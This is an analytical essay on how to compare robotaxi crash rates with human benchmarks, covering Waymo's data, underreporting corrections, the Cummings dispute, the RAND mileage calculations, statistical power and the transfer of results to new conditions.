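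Most of the gap comes from the difference in area. The institute used the census definition of the San Francisco urbanised area, which includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County during the study period. In 2022 the county had about 10% of the area's surface-street miles but 30% of the vehicles in injury crashes. The rate outside the county was therefore only about 1.1 per million miles. This is approximate, because the two studies define surface streets differently and the county figures cover only passenger vehicles.

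The second step corrects for injury crashes that are never reported to the police, which Waymo's researchers estimate are 32% of all injury crashes. The third step applies the location weighting, although Waymo's current figure also covers a larger service area than the 2022 county data.

Vehicle type makes little difference, since counting only passenger vehicles raised the police-reported crash rate in San Francisco County by 4%. The choice of years could matter slightly more. The official mileage estimate for the urbanised area rose by 29% in 2024 while the number of injury crashes barely changed, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. If the mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, the institute's figure would be about 1.40 instead of 1.27.

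The institute defends using the wider area by saying that people drive throughout it and that it is easy to define. But the county is the better match for judging how well Waymo drives on its own streets. The two sources disagree much less about Waymo's advantage than about the human rate, because they also count Waymo's crashes differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury, while the institute excluded cases such as one where a person complained of pain but left the scene. The institute's figures imply that Waymo has 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and Waymo's imply 90% fewer.

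### Missing damage reports in California

Waymo's advantage in San Francisco is 75% for injury crashes but only 35% for all crashes, and the area mismatch doesn't explain this gap. Within Phoenix and within Los Angeles, the two percentages differ by at most seven percentage points.

Incomplete records may be the reason. California requires police agencies to send injury crashes to the state database, but not crashes that only damage property. The California Highway Patrol, quoted by Scanlon and colleagues, says that some agencies send "only partial numbers" of these, "or none at all". In the institute's data, 47% of human crashes in the San Francisco area had no recorded injury, compared with 71% in Phoenix. The same data show that Waymo had 12% more crashes with no recorded injury per mile than human drivers did in San Francisco, but 74% fewer in Phoenix.

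If the San Francisco area actually had as many damage-only crashes per injury crash as Austin, the human crash rate would be 3.1 per million miles instead of 2.4, and Waymo's rate would be 50% lower than the human rate. With Phoenix's ratio, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower. Austin's ratio is probably the better guide because Texas and California both set the reporting threshold at $1,000 of damage, while Arizona sets it at $300.

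This explanation is an inference. Scanlon and colleagues found the same shortage of damage-only crashes in the county data but could not establish whether San Francisco's agencies leave reports out. A dense city may also have more crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, which usually injure someone. Waymo had only 20 crashes without a recorded injury in San Francisco, so chance could explain part of the pattern.

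Even if the reports are incomplete, that is probably not the main reason for the 35% figure. Waymo's rate of 1.56 per million miles is 73% lower than Scanlon and colleagues' police-reported rate of 5.86 for the county. This is close to the results in Phoenix and Los Angeles, even though the comparison uses the same incomplete state database. The 35% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how Waymo compares with people driving in the city itself, and is probably much too low.

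### Crashes that nobody reports

If a fraction u of crashes never reaches the police, then:

actual crash rate = reported crash rate ÷ (1 − u)

Waymo's correction for injury crashes uses u = 0.32, which multiplies the human rate by about 1.5. Without the correction, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which is still a large reduction.

For minor crashes, the correction is much larger and less certain. The federal estimate is that 60% of damage-only crashes go unreported, which means multiplying the reported count by 2.5. A study that recorded people's everyday driving put the figure at 84%, for a multiplier of more than 6. *Method for recovering data on unreported low-severity crashes* (2025) estimates 77% for damage-only rear-end crashes. As the unreported share u approaches 1, small differences in it change the benchmark a lot.

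*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. The table gives its results for Waymo's first 1.76 million driverless miles in San Francisco.

| Crashes counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any damage or injury, against corrected police reports | 16.5 | 10.5 | 57% higher |
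| The same, leaving out Waymo's impacts below 1 mph | 8.0 | 10.5 | 24% lower |
| Any damage or injury, against recorded ride-hail driving | 19.4 | 64.9 | 70% lower |
| Police-reported | 1.7 | 5.9 | 71% lower |
| Any injury, against corrected police reports | 0.6 | 5.8 | 90% lower |

A crash is "below 1 mph" if it changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo says these crashes make up 41% of the collisions it now reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Nobody knows how many of them a human driver would have noticed or reported. The ride-hail figure, which Cruise used as its benchmark, probably overcounts crashes, because it may include events such as hitting a kerb without damage.

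Kusano and colleagues conclude that the results for minor crashes are inconclusive, which seems right. Their comparisons of police-reported crashes and injury crashes are better matched, but in San Francisco the first rested on three crashes and the second on one. The institute's 25 crashes there are a firmer basis for comparison.

More serious crashes need less correction for underreporting, but perhaps not as little as national figures suggest. The federal government estimates that 6% of seriously injured people never appear in a police report. San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police reports and found no report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Waymo does not correct its serious-injury benchmark, so the benchmark may be too low and Waymo's advantage understated.

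### Crashes, crashed vehicles and the Cummings dispute

By contrast, Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, found in a 2024 paper that Waymo's vehicles crashed about four times as often as human drivers. Waymo's researchers have criticised this calculation in detail.

One objection is that some comparisons count crashes for human drivers but vehicles in crashes for robotaxis. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles has the same crash rate as each driver, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with one crash per 200 miles. US police-reported crashes involve 1.78 vehicles on average, so the error is slightly smaller on real data. Scanlon and colleagues list Cummings's paper among five that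 made this error.

Kusano and colleagues also object that Cummings compared every contact Waymo reported, however slight, with human drivers' crashes that were serious enough to be reported to the police. She compared vehicles operating in California with a national crash rate for human drivers, and her data mixed driverless operation with tests that had a person behind the wheel.

Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports more recent figures from Cummings. By these figures, human drivers had 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-interstate roads, Waymo had about 1,000 and ride-hail drivers had nearly 1,400. Waymo's rate is again more than four times the human average.

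The 224 seems to be a count of crashes rather than vehicles, because it is close to the crash figure for similar roads in Scanlon and colleagues' national data. Multiplying it by 1.78 gives about 400, which makes Waymo's rate 2.5 times the human rate. Adding an estimate of unreported crashes, with the lower of the two corrections for minor damage, raises the human rate to about 890, and Waymo's rate is then only about 1.1 times as high. With the higher correction, Waymo's rate would be about half the human rate.

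The fourfold difference therefore comes mostly from counting differently on each side. The critics work for Waymo, but anyone can check the number of vehicles per crash in public data, and the institute's independent researchers also judged most reported robotaxi incidents too minor for a police report. But correcting the comparison doesn't show that Waymo has fewer minor crashes than human drivers do.

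Cummings's comparison of Waymo with ride-hail drivers is better matched, because the two do similar work. She told Land Line that Waymo is "at best" on a par with those drivers. According to the article, the differences in crash rates are not statistically significant, and Cummings went on to study the causes of the crashes instead.

### Empty cars and tow trucks

Injury counts favour a vehicle that often has nobody inside. In the institute's study, the Waymo was empty in 31 of its 64 crashes. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes in which the Waymo had passengers.

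If crashes of empty vehicles had injured people as often as crashes of occupied vehicles did, there would have been about 29 crashes with known or possible injuries instead of 21. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in these crashes would fall from 75% to about 66%. This adjustment is rough because trips with passengers may use different streets or happen at different times, but it suggests that empty seats account for only a modest part of the advantage.

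Whether to make the adjustment depends on the claim. An empty car that hits a pole has no occupant to injure, so the raw figure is suitable for counting injuries per mile of traffic, but it overstates how well the system drives.

Towing has the opposite effect. A person's car usually needs a tow because it is too damaged to drive, but a robotaxi may need one because a light impact broke a sensor or because the company doesn't allow it to continue. Jang found 791 crashes in the federal data in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since automated vehicles were disproportionately the ones standing still when hit.

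An analyst who counts every crash with a tow as serious will count many minor robotaxi crashes as serious. In Jang's data, backing crashes looked 10.3 times as common among serious driverless crashes as among serious human-driven crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained in the serious group. For the same reason, Scanlon and colleagues recommend against using tow-away rates and prefer to count crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

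### Comparing the mix of crashes instead

Jang's main comparison is of the mix of crash types. This doesn't require mileage data, so it can include companies that don't publish how far they drive. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents, of which 828 were from 2021 to 2024, the years the human data covers.

Driverless crashes were hard to select because companies report them differently. When nobody is driving, Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, but Cruise enters a remote operator. Keeping only the "none" reports leaves 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators gives 576 crashes and brings in other companies, but a person may have been steering some of those vehicles remotely. Jang ran the analysis both ways, with several definitions of a serious or reportable crash, and found the smaller shares of single-vehicle crashes and of turns across another vehicle's path every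 time.

The single-vehicle result is the stronger one. The language model that classified the crashes got the type right in 74% of the cases Jang could check, but its mistakes made the single-vehicle difference look smaller than it was. The federal data have no field that identifies turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang could only test how large the error might be. The result for these turns held in most of the tests, but not all.

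Neither result gives a crash rate. The two kinds of comparison are related like this:

rate ratio for one type of crash = overall rate ratio × ratio of that type's shares

In the institute's data, another vehicle rear-ended the Waymo in 20% of Waymo's crashes and the human driver in 11% of human drivers' crashes, so Waymo's share was 1.9 times as high. But Waymo's overall crash rate per mile was 0.32 times the human rate. Other vehicles therefore rear-ended Waymos about 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers (0.32 × 1.9 ≈ 0.6), although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be chance.

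Cummings also found that nearly half of the crashes involving Waymo, Cruise and Zoox vehicles were rear-end collisions, about twice the proportion for human drivers. She attributed many of them to the vehicles braking suddenly for things that were not there. That explanation is consistent with the high proportion, but the proportion would also be high if the vehicles braked normally and avoided most other kinds of crash.

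By the same formula, Jang's range for single-vehicle crashes, 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, could fit very different single-vehicle crash rates. If a fleet's overall crash rate were 68% below the human rate, its single-vehicle rate would be 82% to 94% below the human rate. If the fleet crashed four times as often as people, its single-vehicle rate could be from 24% below the human rate to more than double it.

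Jang and the institute also rely on crash descriptions that the companies wrote. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the language model identified this from the text in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the contact points to work out who hit whom. The institute's researchers read the descriptions themselves, but nearly all were partly blacked out, and a few completely. Teoh and colleagues consider reading descriptions this way unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to collect standard codes for damage and crash type, along with monthly mileage from every company.

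## How much driving it takes to show a difference

Even when an analyst counts the same kinds of crash for robotaxis and human drivers, on the same streets and at the same hours, the two rates may differ by chance. How much they vary by chance depends on the number of crashes, so a fleet can drive a very long way and still have too few rare crashes to answer questions about them.

### Rare events and the rule of three

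Researchers usually model crash counts with the Poisson distribution. It assumes that every mile carries the same small risk and that one crash doesn't make another more or less likely. If a fleet averages λ crashes per mile and drives n miles, the expected number of crashes is λn, and the probability of exactly k crashes is:

P(k) = (λn)ᵏ × e^(−λn) ÷ k!

The standard deviation of the crash count is the square root of the expected number. A fleet with 100 expected crashes will therefore usually have between 80 and 120, while a fleet with 4 expected crashes could easily have 1 or 8. Driving four times as far halves the relative uncertainty.

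For a fleet with no crashes, k is 0 and the formula shrinks to e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n miles without a failure is about 3/n. The true rate could be far lower. A person who has driven 30,000 miles without a crash has shown only that their rate is probably below one crash per 10,000 miles, and a rate as high as that would be terrible.

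In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, at the 95% level, that its death rate is no higher.

### The RAND study

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009, with 11 crashes, two of which caused injuries. The times in brackets assume a fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

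| Miles needed to show | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it equals this | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
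| A rate 20% below this, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The report contains three figures in the billions of miles that are easy to confuse. The 8.8 billion figure is the distance needed to estimate a death rate precisely, without comparing it to another rate. A 95% confidence interval that extends 20% either side of the estimate requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

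The other two figures, 5 billion and 11 billion, are for showing that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one is in fact safer than human drivers. They differ in statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when it exists. After 5 billion miles the power is only 50%, so a fleet that really was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. Kalra and Paddock get 11 billion miles by raising the power to 80%:

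n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − a))²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and a is the fleet's rate, which is 20% lower. The 1.645 sets the risk of wrongly declaring the fleet safer at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference, at 80%. Replacing 0.842 with 0 gives the 5 billion miles.

These distances are optimistic in some ways. The calculation treats the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and may keep changing. It also treats deaths as independent events, although one crash can kill several people. The study assumed the vehicles could drive anywhere a person can, so its human rate covers all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles and heavy trucks.

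### Large differences in common crashes

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not simply "drive their way to safety". That was reasonable for deaths and modest improvements, but it doesn't hold for every safety claim based on mileage, although people sometimes apply it that broadly. In the formula, the required distance depends on how many failures human drivers would have had over the same miles, and the number needed falls steeply as the difference between the system and human drivers grows.

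The table gives the driving distance needed for at least 80% power. The rates for injury crashes and serious-injury crashes are Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, 3.77 and 0.21 per million miles.

| True reduction | Failures expected of human drivers | Miles, injury crashes | Miles, serious-injury crashes | Miles, deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 124 | 33 million | 590 million | 11.3 billion |
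| 50% | 19 | 5 million | 93 million | 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 6.3 | 1.7 million | 30 million | 580 million |
| 95% | 3 | 0.8 million | 14 million | 275 million |

The top row uses the RAND formula, which approximates the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. The other rows use the Poisson distribution itself, because the approximation is poor for small counts. (An exact calculation would raise the top row by about a sixth.)

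If a system prevents 80% of injury crashes, under 2 million miles of driving can be enough to show that it has fewer of them than human drivers. A fleet would have to drive more than 6,000 times as far to show a 20% reduction in deaths.

Fleets have also grown well beyond the 100 vehicles RAND assumed. Waymo's total rose from 220.6 million rider-only miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June. RAND's fleet would have needed more than two years to drive those 50.7 million miles. At that quarter's pace, Waymo would drive 580 million miles in less than three years, but 11.3 billion would still take more than 50.

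### What Waymo's miles can settle so far

The intervals below come from Waymo's counts through June 2026, except in the last row. They cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes, and they treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | 95% interval for the difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 79% to 85% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 77% to 85% lower |
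| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85% to 99% lower |
| Death | about 6 | at least 2 | 96% lower to 21% higher |

Chance cannot explain the results for injuries, airbags or serious injuries. It could explain the result for deaths.

At least three fatal crashes have involved driverless Waymo vehicles. NBC Bay Area reported that a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 was the first fatal one involving any driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit a turning Waymo from behind. The impact threw him or her in front of another car, and the motorcyclist later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed from 24 mph to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez's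 *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026).

Only the San Francisco and Tempe crashes belong in the table, because the Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's data. The human figure is a rough estimate from the counts of Teoh and colleagues, in which 4,895 vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the RAND rate, mainly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths and leaves out freeways. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would be expected to have about six vehicles in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, and would have two or fewer about 6% of the time.

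Waymo's vehicles seem to have played little part in causing the Tempe and Dallas deaths, which is useful to know when there are so few deaths. But an analyst who drops such crashes from Waymo's count must also drop them from the human count, which includes many drivers who were not at fault.

Freeway driving is another open question, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison with people.

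### Two crashes in Austin

Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception to Waymo's good record. In the insurance institute's data, Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, or 3.60 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers.

The 95% interval for a count of two crashes runs from 0.242 to 7.22 expected crashes. The chance of two or more crashes is below 2.5% if fewer than 0.242 are expected, and the chance of two or fewer is below 2.5% if more than 7.22 are expected. Dividing by 0.555 million miles gives an interval of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's true rate in Austin could have been anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

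The study could not have shown with statistical significance that Waymo was safer than human drivers in Austin, even if Waymo had had no crashes there. Human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes on average over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had none about 15% of the time.

"No significant difference" in Austin therefore does not mean "about as safe as people". To support a claim of equal safety, a study has to rule out differences large enough to matter. Kalra and Paddock mention one way to do this, a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a system is at most some small amount worse. If Waymo's true rate in Austin equaled the human rate, showing with 80% power that it was no more than 20% higher would take about 44 million miles, 80 times the distance in the study.

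Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. It had about 11 injury crashes there, compared with 68 expected for human drivers, and the 95% interval for the reduction is 71% to 92%. The institute counted police-reportable crashes rather than injury crashes, but this result still makes it very unlikely that Austin is a real exception.

### Splitting the data into slices

Comparing like with like means dividing the driving by place, road type and hour, which leaves fewer crashes in each slice. Suppose a system halves the crash rate, and human drivers would have had 20 crashes over the miles it drove. The study then has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the analyst splits the miles into ten equal slices and tests each one separately, human drivers would have had two crashes in each. By the rule of three, even a slice with no crashes is too little evidence to show a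 difference, so the study can no longer detect it.

Waymo's overall result for airbag crashes is very clear, but there were too few head-on collisions to show a difference for that type alone. Its vehicles had nine head-on collisions with an airbag deployment, compared with 13 expected, and the interval runs from 68% fewer to 31% more.

How much precision an analyst loses by slicing the data depends on whose data has to be split. The location adjustment described earlier splits only the human crashes, which are plentiful, and keeps one pooled count for Waymo. No cell needs to contain a Waymo crash, so the adjustment removes much of the confounding with little loss of precision.

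Predicting how a system would do with a different mix of roads takes much more driving, because the analyst needs the system's own crash rate on each type of road. Suppose the invented system from earlier, with 1 crash per million miles on easy roads and 6 on hard ones, drives 10 million miles, 95% of them on easy roads. On average, it would have 9.5 crashes on easy roads and 3 on hard ones. One extra crash on a hard road raises its overall rate only from 1.25 to 1.35 per million miles. But if the analyst reweights the results to the human mix, with 40% of miles on hard roads, the same crash raises the estimate from 3.0 to 3.8. The reweighted estimate is more useful, but 80% of it comes from just three crashes.

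Statisticians sometimes compromise by pulling each slice's rate towards the average of all the slices, most strongly where there are few crashes. This makes the estimates steadier, but it assumes the slices resemble each other. That assumption is least likely to hold for a slice with unusual hazards, such as driving on flooded roads.

### Precise and wrong

Driving more miles does not reduce confounding. In the same invented example, the raw comparison shows the system having 65% fewer crashes than human drivers, but the difference is 43% when both are compared on the system's mix of roads and 17% on the human mix.

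Suppose the fleet has driven 4 million miles and had five crashes. The raw comparison gives 65% fewer crashes, with a 95% interval of 19% to 89%, which includes the 43% and almost reaches the 17%. After 400 million miles and 500 crashes, the estimate is still 65%, but the interval has narrowed to 62% to 68%, so an analyst who reads it as a measure of driving skill is now almost certain of the wrong answer.

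Tesla recorded 715 major collisions with FSD, enough that the margin of error from chance is only about 7%, but matching the roads alone cut the reduction in collisions from 61% to 49%. Publishing the weather and time of day for the existing miles would be far more useful than collecting another billion miles.

Waymo's interval for injury crashes also understates the uncertainty, because it leaves out error in the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo notes that calculating a confidence interval for that correction is not straightforward. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%, which is below the interval of 79% to 85%.

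Waymo compared 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million of its own miles with varying amounts of human driving. Beyond 100 million human miles, more human data barely changed the interval, because the small number of robotaxi crashes was the main limit on precision. A local benchmark is therefore almost as precise as a national one, and much less biased.

### Software updates

The Poisson calculation assumes a fixed crash rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them by release would reduce statistical power. It points out that recent miles make up a growing share of the total. About 100 million of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026.

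Pooling is suitable for estimating how Waymo's service has affected road safety so far, but it is a poor way to find out whether the latest release is worse than the previous one. Suppose a new release doubles the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles and drives 5 million miles before the next release. The pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.68. Testing that release by itself would reveal the change about a third of the time, because the expected number of crashes would rise only from 3.4 to 6.7.

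The faulty release would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. Mileage can therefore show fairly quickly that a release is better than human drivers, but showing that it is no worse than its predecessor takes much longer. A developer has to rely mostly on simulations and other tests before the release for that second comparison.

### Crashes with a common cause

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but robotaxis in one fleet run the same software, so one fault can affect all of them. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost its whole fleet because of the risk that its cars would drive into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In April, Apollo Go robotaxis, run by the Chinese company Baidu, suddenly stopped all over Wuhan, including on freeways. Several crashes seem to have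 resulted, according to Understanding AI.

When crashes come in clusters, a count contains less information than it seems to. If 20 crashes happen as ten pairs, the margin of error is about 62% instead of 44%. Even an ordinary collision can create a pair, because Waymo's method counts crashed vehicles and one collision can involve two Waymos. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) describes a collision of this kind in November 2026 that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

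Clusters matter most for the rule of three. A clean record over 275 million miles puts an upper bound on how often fatal incidents start, but not on how many people each one kills. A fault could stay hidden through 300 million miles of excellent driving and then cause 50 crashes in one afternoon.

### Stopping early and choosing which cities to show

Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that Waymo's results after about 100 million miles resemble those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment clearly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* objects that deaths are too rare to justify such confidence and that the driving covers too few places and conditions.

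Stopping when results look good can produce false findings. Suppose two fleets are equally safe, and an analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of miles. At least one test will show a "significant" difference about 14% of the time, or about 19% of the time with ten batches. Trials that allow early stopping therefore use a stricter threshold for each test, about 1.6% instead of 5% when there are five equally strict tests.

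Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is large enough to pass any such threshold, so Slotkin is right about injuries. CleanTechnica is right that 100 million miles could not settle whether Waymo reduces deaths, although settling it would take "billions" only if the improvement is modest. Its stronger objection to the analogy is about places and conditions. Waymo's miles were not assigned at random, as patients are in a trial, and no stopping rule corrects for that.

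A company could also mislead by choosing which cities to show. Suppose a fleet no safer than human drivers operates in 20 cities, and human drivers would be expected to have three serious crashes over the same number of miles in each city. On average, the fleet will have no serious crashes in one of the 20. The company could truthfully announce "100% fewer serious crashes" there and say nothing about the other 19.

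Waymo says it shows only cities with enough miles for a statistical comparison, and that it evaluates new outcomes once a power analysis suggests it could detect a difference. Rules like these are much safer than choosing by results, as long as the company sets them before looking at the crash data. But the number of miles needed depends on the outcome. Atlanta first appeared in the June release, with 5.4 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 35 injury crashes over that distance but only about one serious-injury crash, so Atlanta had enough miles to compare injury crashes but not serious-injury crashes.

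The rule also limits the overall figures to established cities. All 271.3 million miles come from the five areas shown, so newer cities such as Dallas contribute no miles or crashes. If the system does worse in its first months in a city, the published average will be slow to reflect it.

### Combining the miles with other evidence

A developer has evidence of safety besides miles driven, such as simulations, closed-course tests and design reviews. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the road record. An assessor first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities make up the prior, which the assessor then updates using the road record. But few people could justify a detailed prior for rates as low as one death per billion miles, and an optimistic prior can determine the conclusion before the road record is considered.

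Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have applied conservative Bayesian inference to automated driving. The assessor states only a limited belief supported by the other evidence, such as a 90% probability that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

Let h be the human rate, ε the low rate in the assessor's statement and θ the probability that the true rate is at or below ε. If there are no deaths, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε. It puts the remaining probability just above h, because of all the rates that are too high, this one is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. After n miles without a death:

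probability that the rate is at most h = θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−hn))

If h is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 76 million death-free miles to reach 95%. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 300 million, and one who starts at 10% needs 524 million. Good prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but a doubtful assessor may need more than the 275 million miles given by the rule of three.

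A single death greatly increases the number of miles needed. The assessor must then also state a lowest plausible death rate, because otherwise the least favourable prior would put all of θ on a rate of zero, which one death would rule out. If that lowest rate is a hundredth of the human one, the assessor who started at 90% needs about 500 million miles with one death, compared with 76 million with none.

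The method makes conservative assumptions about the shape of the prior but not about the 90%, which may come largely from the developer's own simulations. It also assumes that future driving will resemble the recorded miles. If the simulations and the road miles both leave out flooded streets, combining them makes the assessor more confident without adding evidence about floods.

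## When results can be carried to new conditions

Test results can predict performance in some new conditions, but every such prediction rests on assumptions about what stays the same.

### Four conditions for a forecast

The simplest forecast takes the failure rate in each slice and averages those rates using the deployment mix. The courier's customer could have worked out this way, before signing, that 5.5% of its parcels would be late. Apart from chance, the forecast is correct if:

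- the failure rate within each slice stays the same
- the slices capture what matters, meaning every factor that affects failures and differs between testing and deployment
- the analyst knows the deployment mix
- every slice in the deployment mix also occurs in the test data, a requirement known as overlap.

The customer's forecast could be wrong for several reasons. The firm's best driver might leave, which would raise the late rate everywhere. The trial farms might have been in a valley and the customer's farms in the hills, so "farm" would cover two kinds of address with different late rates. The customer might misjudge how many parcels it will send to farms. If the customer also ships to islands, the trial provides no evidence about those parcels.

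An analyst can check overlap, and often the mix, by comparing the conditions in the test data with those expected in deployment. The other two requirements concern failure rates that nobody has observed yet, so the analyst has to justify them with an argument about causes.

### Pearl and Bareinboim on carrying results between populations

Two computer scientists, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out how to make such an argument precise. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to apply the result in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, then:

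effect in New York = sum over age groups of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × that age group's share in New York)

This is the same arithmetic as in the courier example, with effects in place of failure rates. Pearl and Bareinboim ask what justifies assuming that the effect at each age carries over.

They then suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency doesn't change how people respond to the treatment, but it tends to correlate with age. If proficiency differs between the cities, New Yorkers may be older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting, or they may learn languages earlier in life, in which case the result applies unchanged. Both explanations can fit the recorded data equally well, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ.

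The same thing can happen with driving data. Suppose a system has 1 crash per million miles in daylight and 4 in darkness, but the analyst records only the hour, not whether it was dark. In June, 20% of evening miles are dark, so the evening rate is 1.6. In December, all evening miles are dark, so the rate is 4. Reweighting by hour would apply June's evening rate of 1.6 to December, even if the analyst knew the December mix of hours perfectly.

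A factor that the system influences needs different treatment. If a robotaxi drives slowly, other drivers may follow it more closely, which affects how often it gets hit. To forecast its crashes in a new city, an analyst would need to know how often drivers there will tailgate the robotaxi, which may differ from how often they tailgate each other.

Pearl and Bareinboim draw these assumptions as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A square marks each part of the system that may work differently in the new population. Leaving a part unmarked means claiming that it works the same way in both populations, and if every part has a square, no result can be carried over. They complain that researchers tend to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because an explicit assumption invites criticism. A robotaxi company that expects its record in Phoenix to hold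 in Boston is assuming that some parts of the system work the same way in both cities, and it would be useful to know which parts.

### What reweighting costs

Reweighting reduces precision even when all four conditions hold. Suppose a test set has 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the deployment mix is 10% easy and 90% hard. Each task gets a weight equal to its slice's share of deployment divided by that slice's share of the test set. An easy task has a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and a hard task has 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so one hard task has as much influence on the result as 81 easy ones.

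The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted tests that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 900 × 0.0123 + 100 × 81, or about 8,111. The effective sample size is 1,000,000 ÷ 8,111, or about 123, which is equivalent to losing almost 88% of the tests. Adding a million easy tests would leave it at about 123, while adding 100 hard tests would double it to about 246.

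The formula assumes that results vary equally in every slice, but results on hard tasks usually vary more. If the system fails 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, the forecast failure rate in deployment is 9.1%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. A thousand tests drawn from the deployment mix would have a standard error of 0.9 points. The original 1,000 tests are therefore about as precise as 113 tests drawn from that mix.

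### Slices with no tests

If hard tasks make up 90% of deployment but none of the test set, the results can't be reweighted, because the weight for a hard task would be 0.9 ÷ 0. The analyst can still bound the deployment failure rate. If the system fails on 1% of easy tasks, the rate is between 0.1% (if it fails on no hard tasks) and 90.1% (if it fails on all of them). This method gives no upper bound for a measure without a natural maximum, such as crashes per mile.

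The bound is tighter when the untested share is small. If testing missed 0.1% of deployment tasks, the missed tasks can add at most one failure per 1,000 deployment tasks. That hardly matters if a failure means a late parcel, but a bound that loose can't support a claim of one failure per million.

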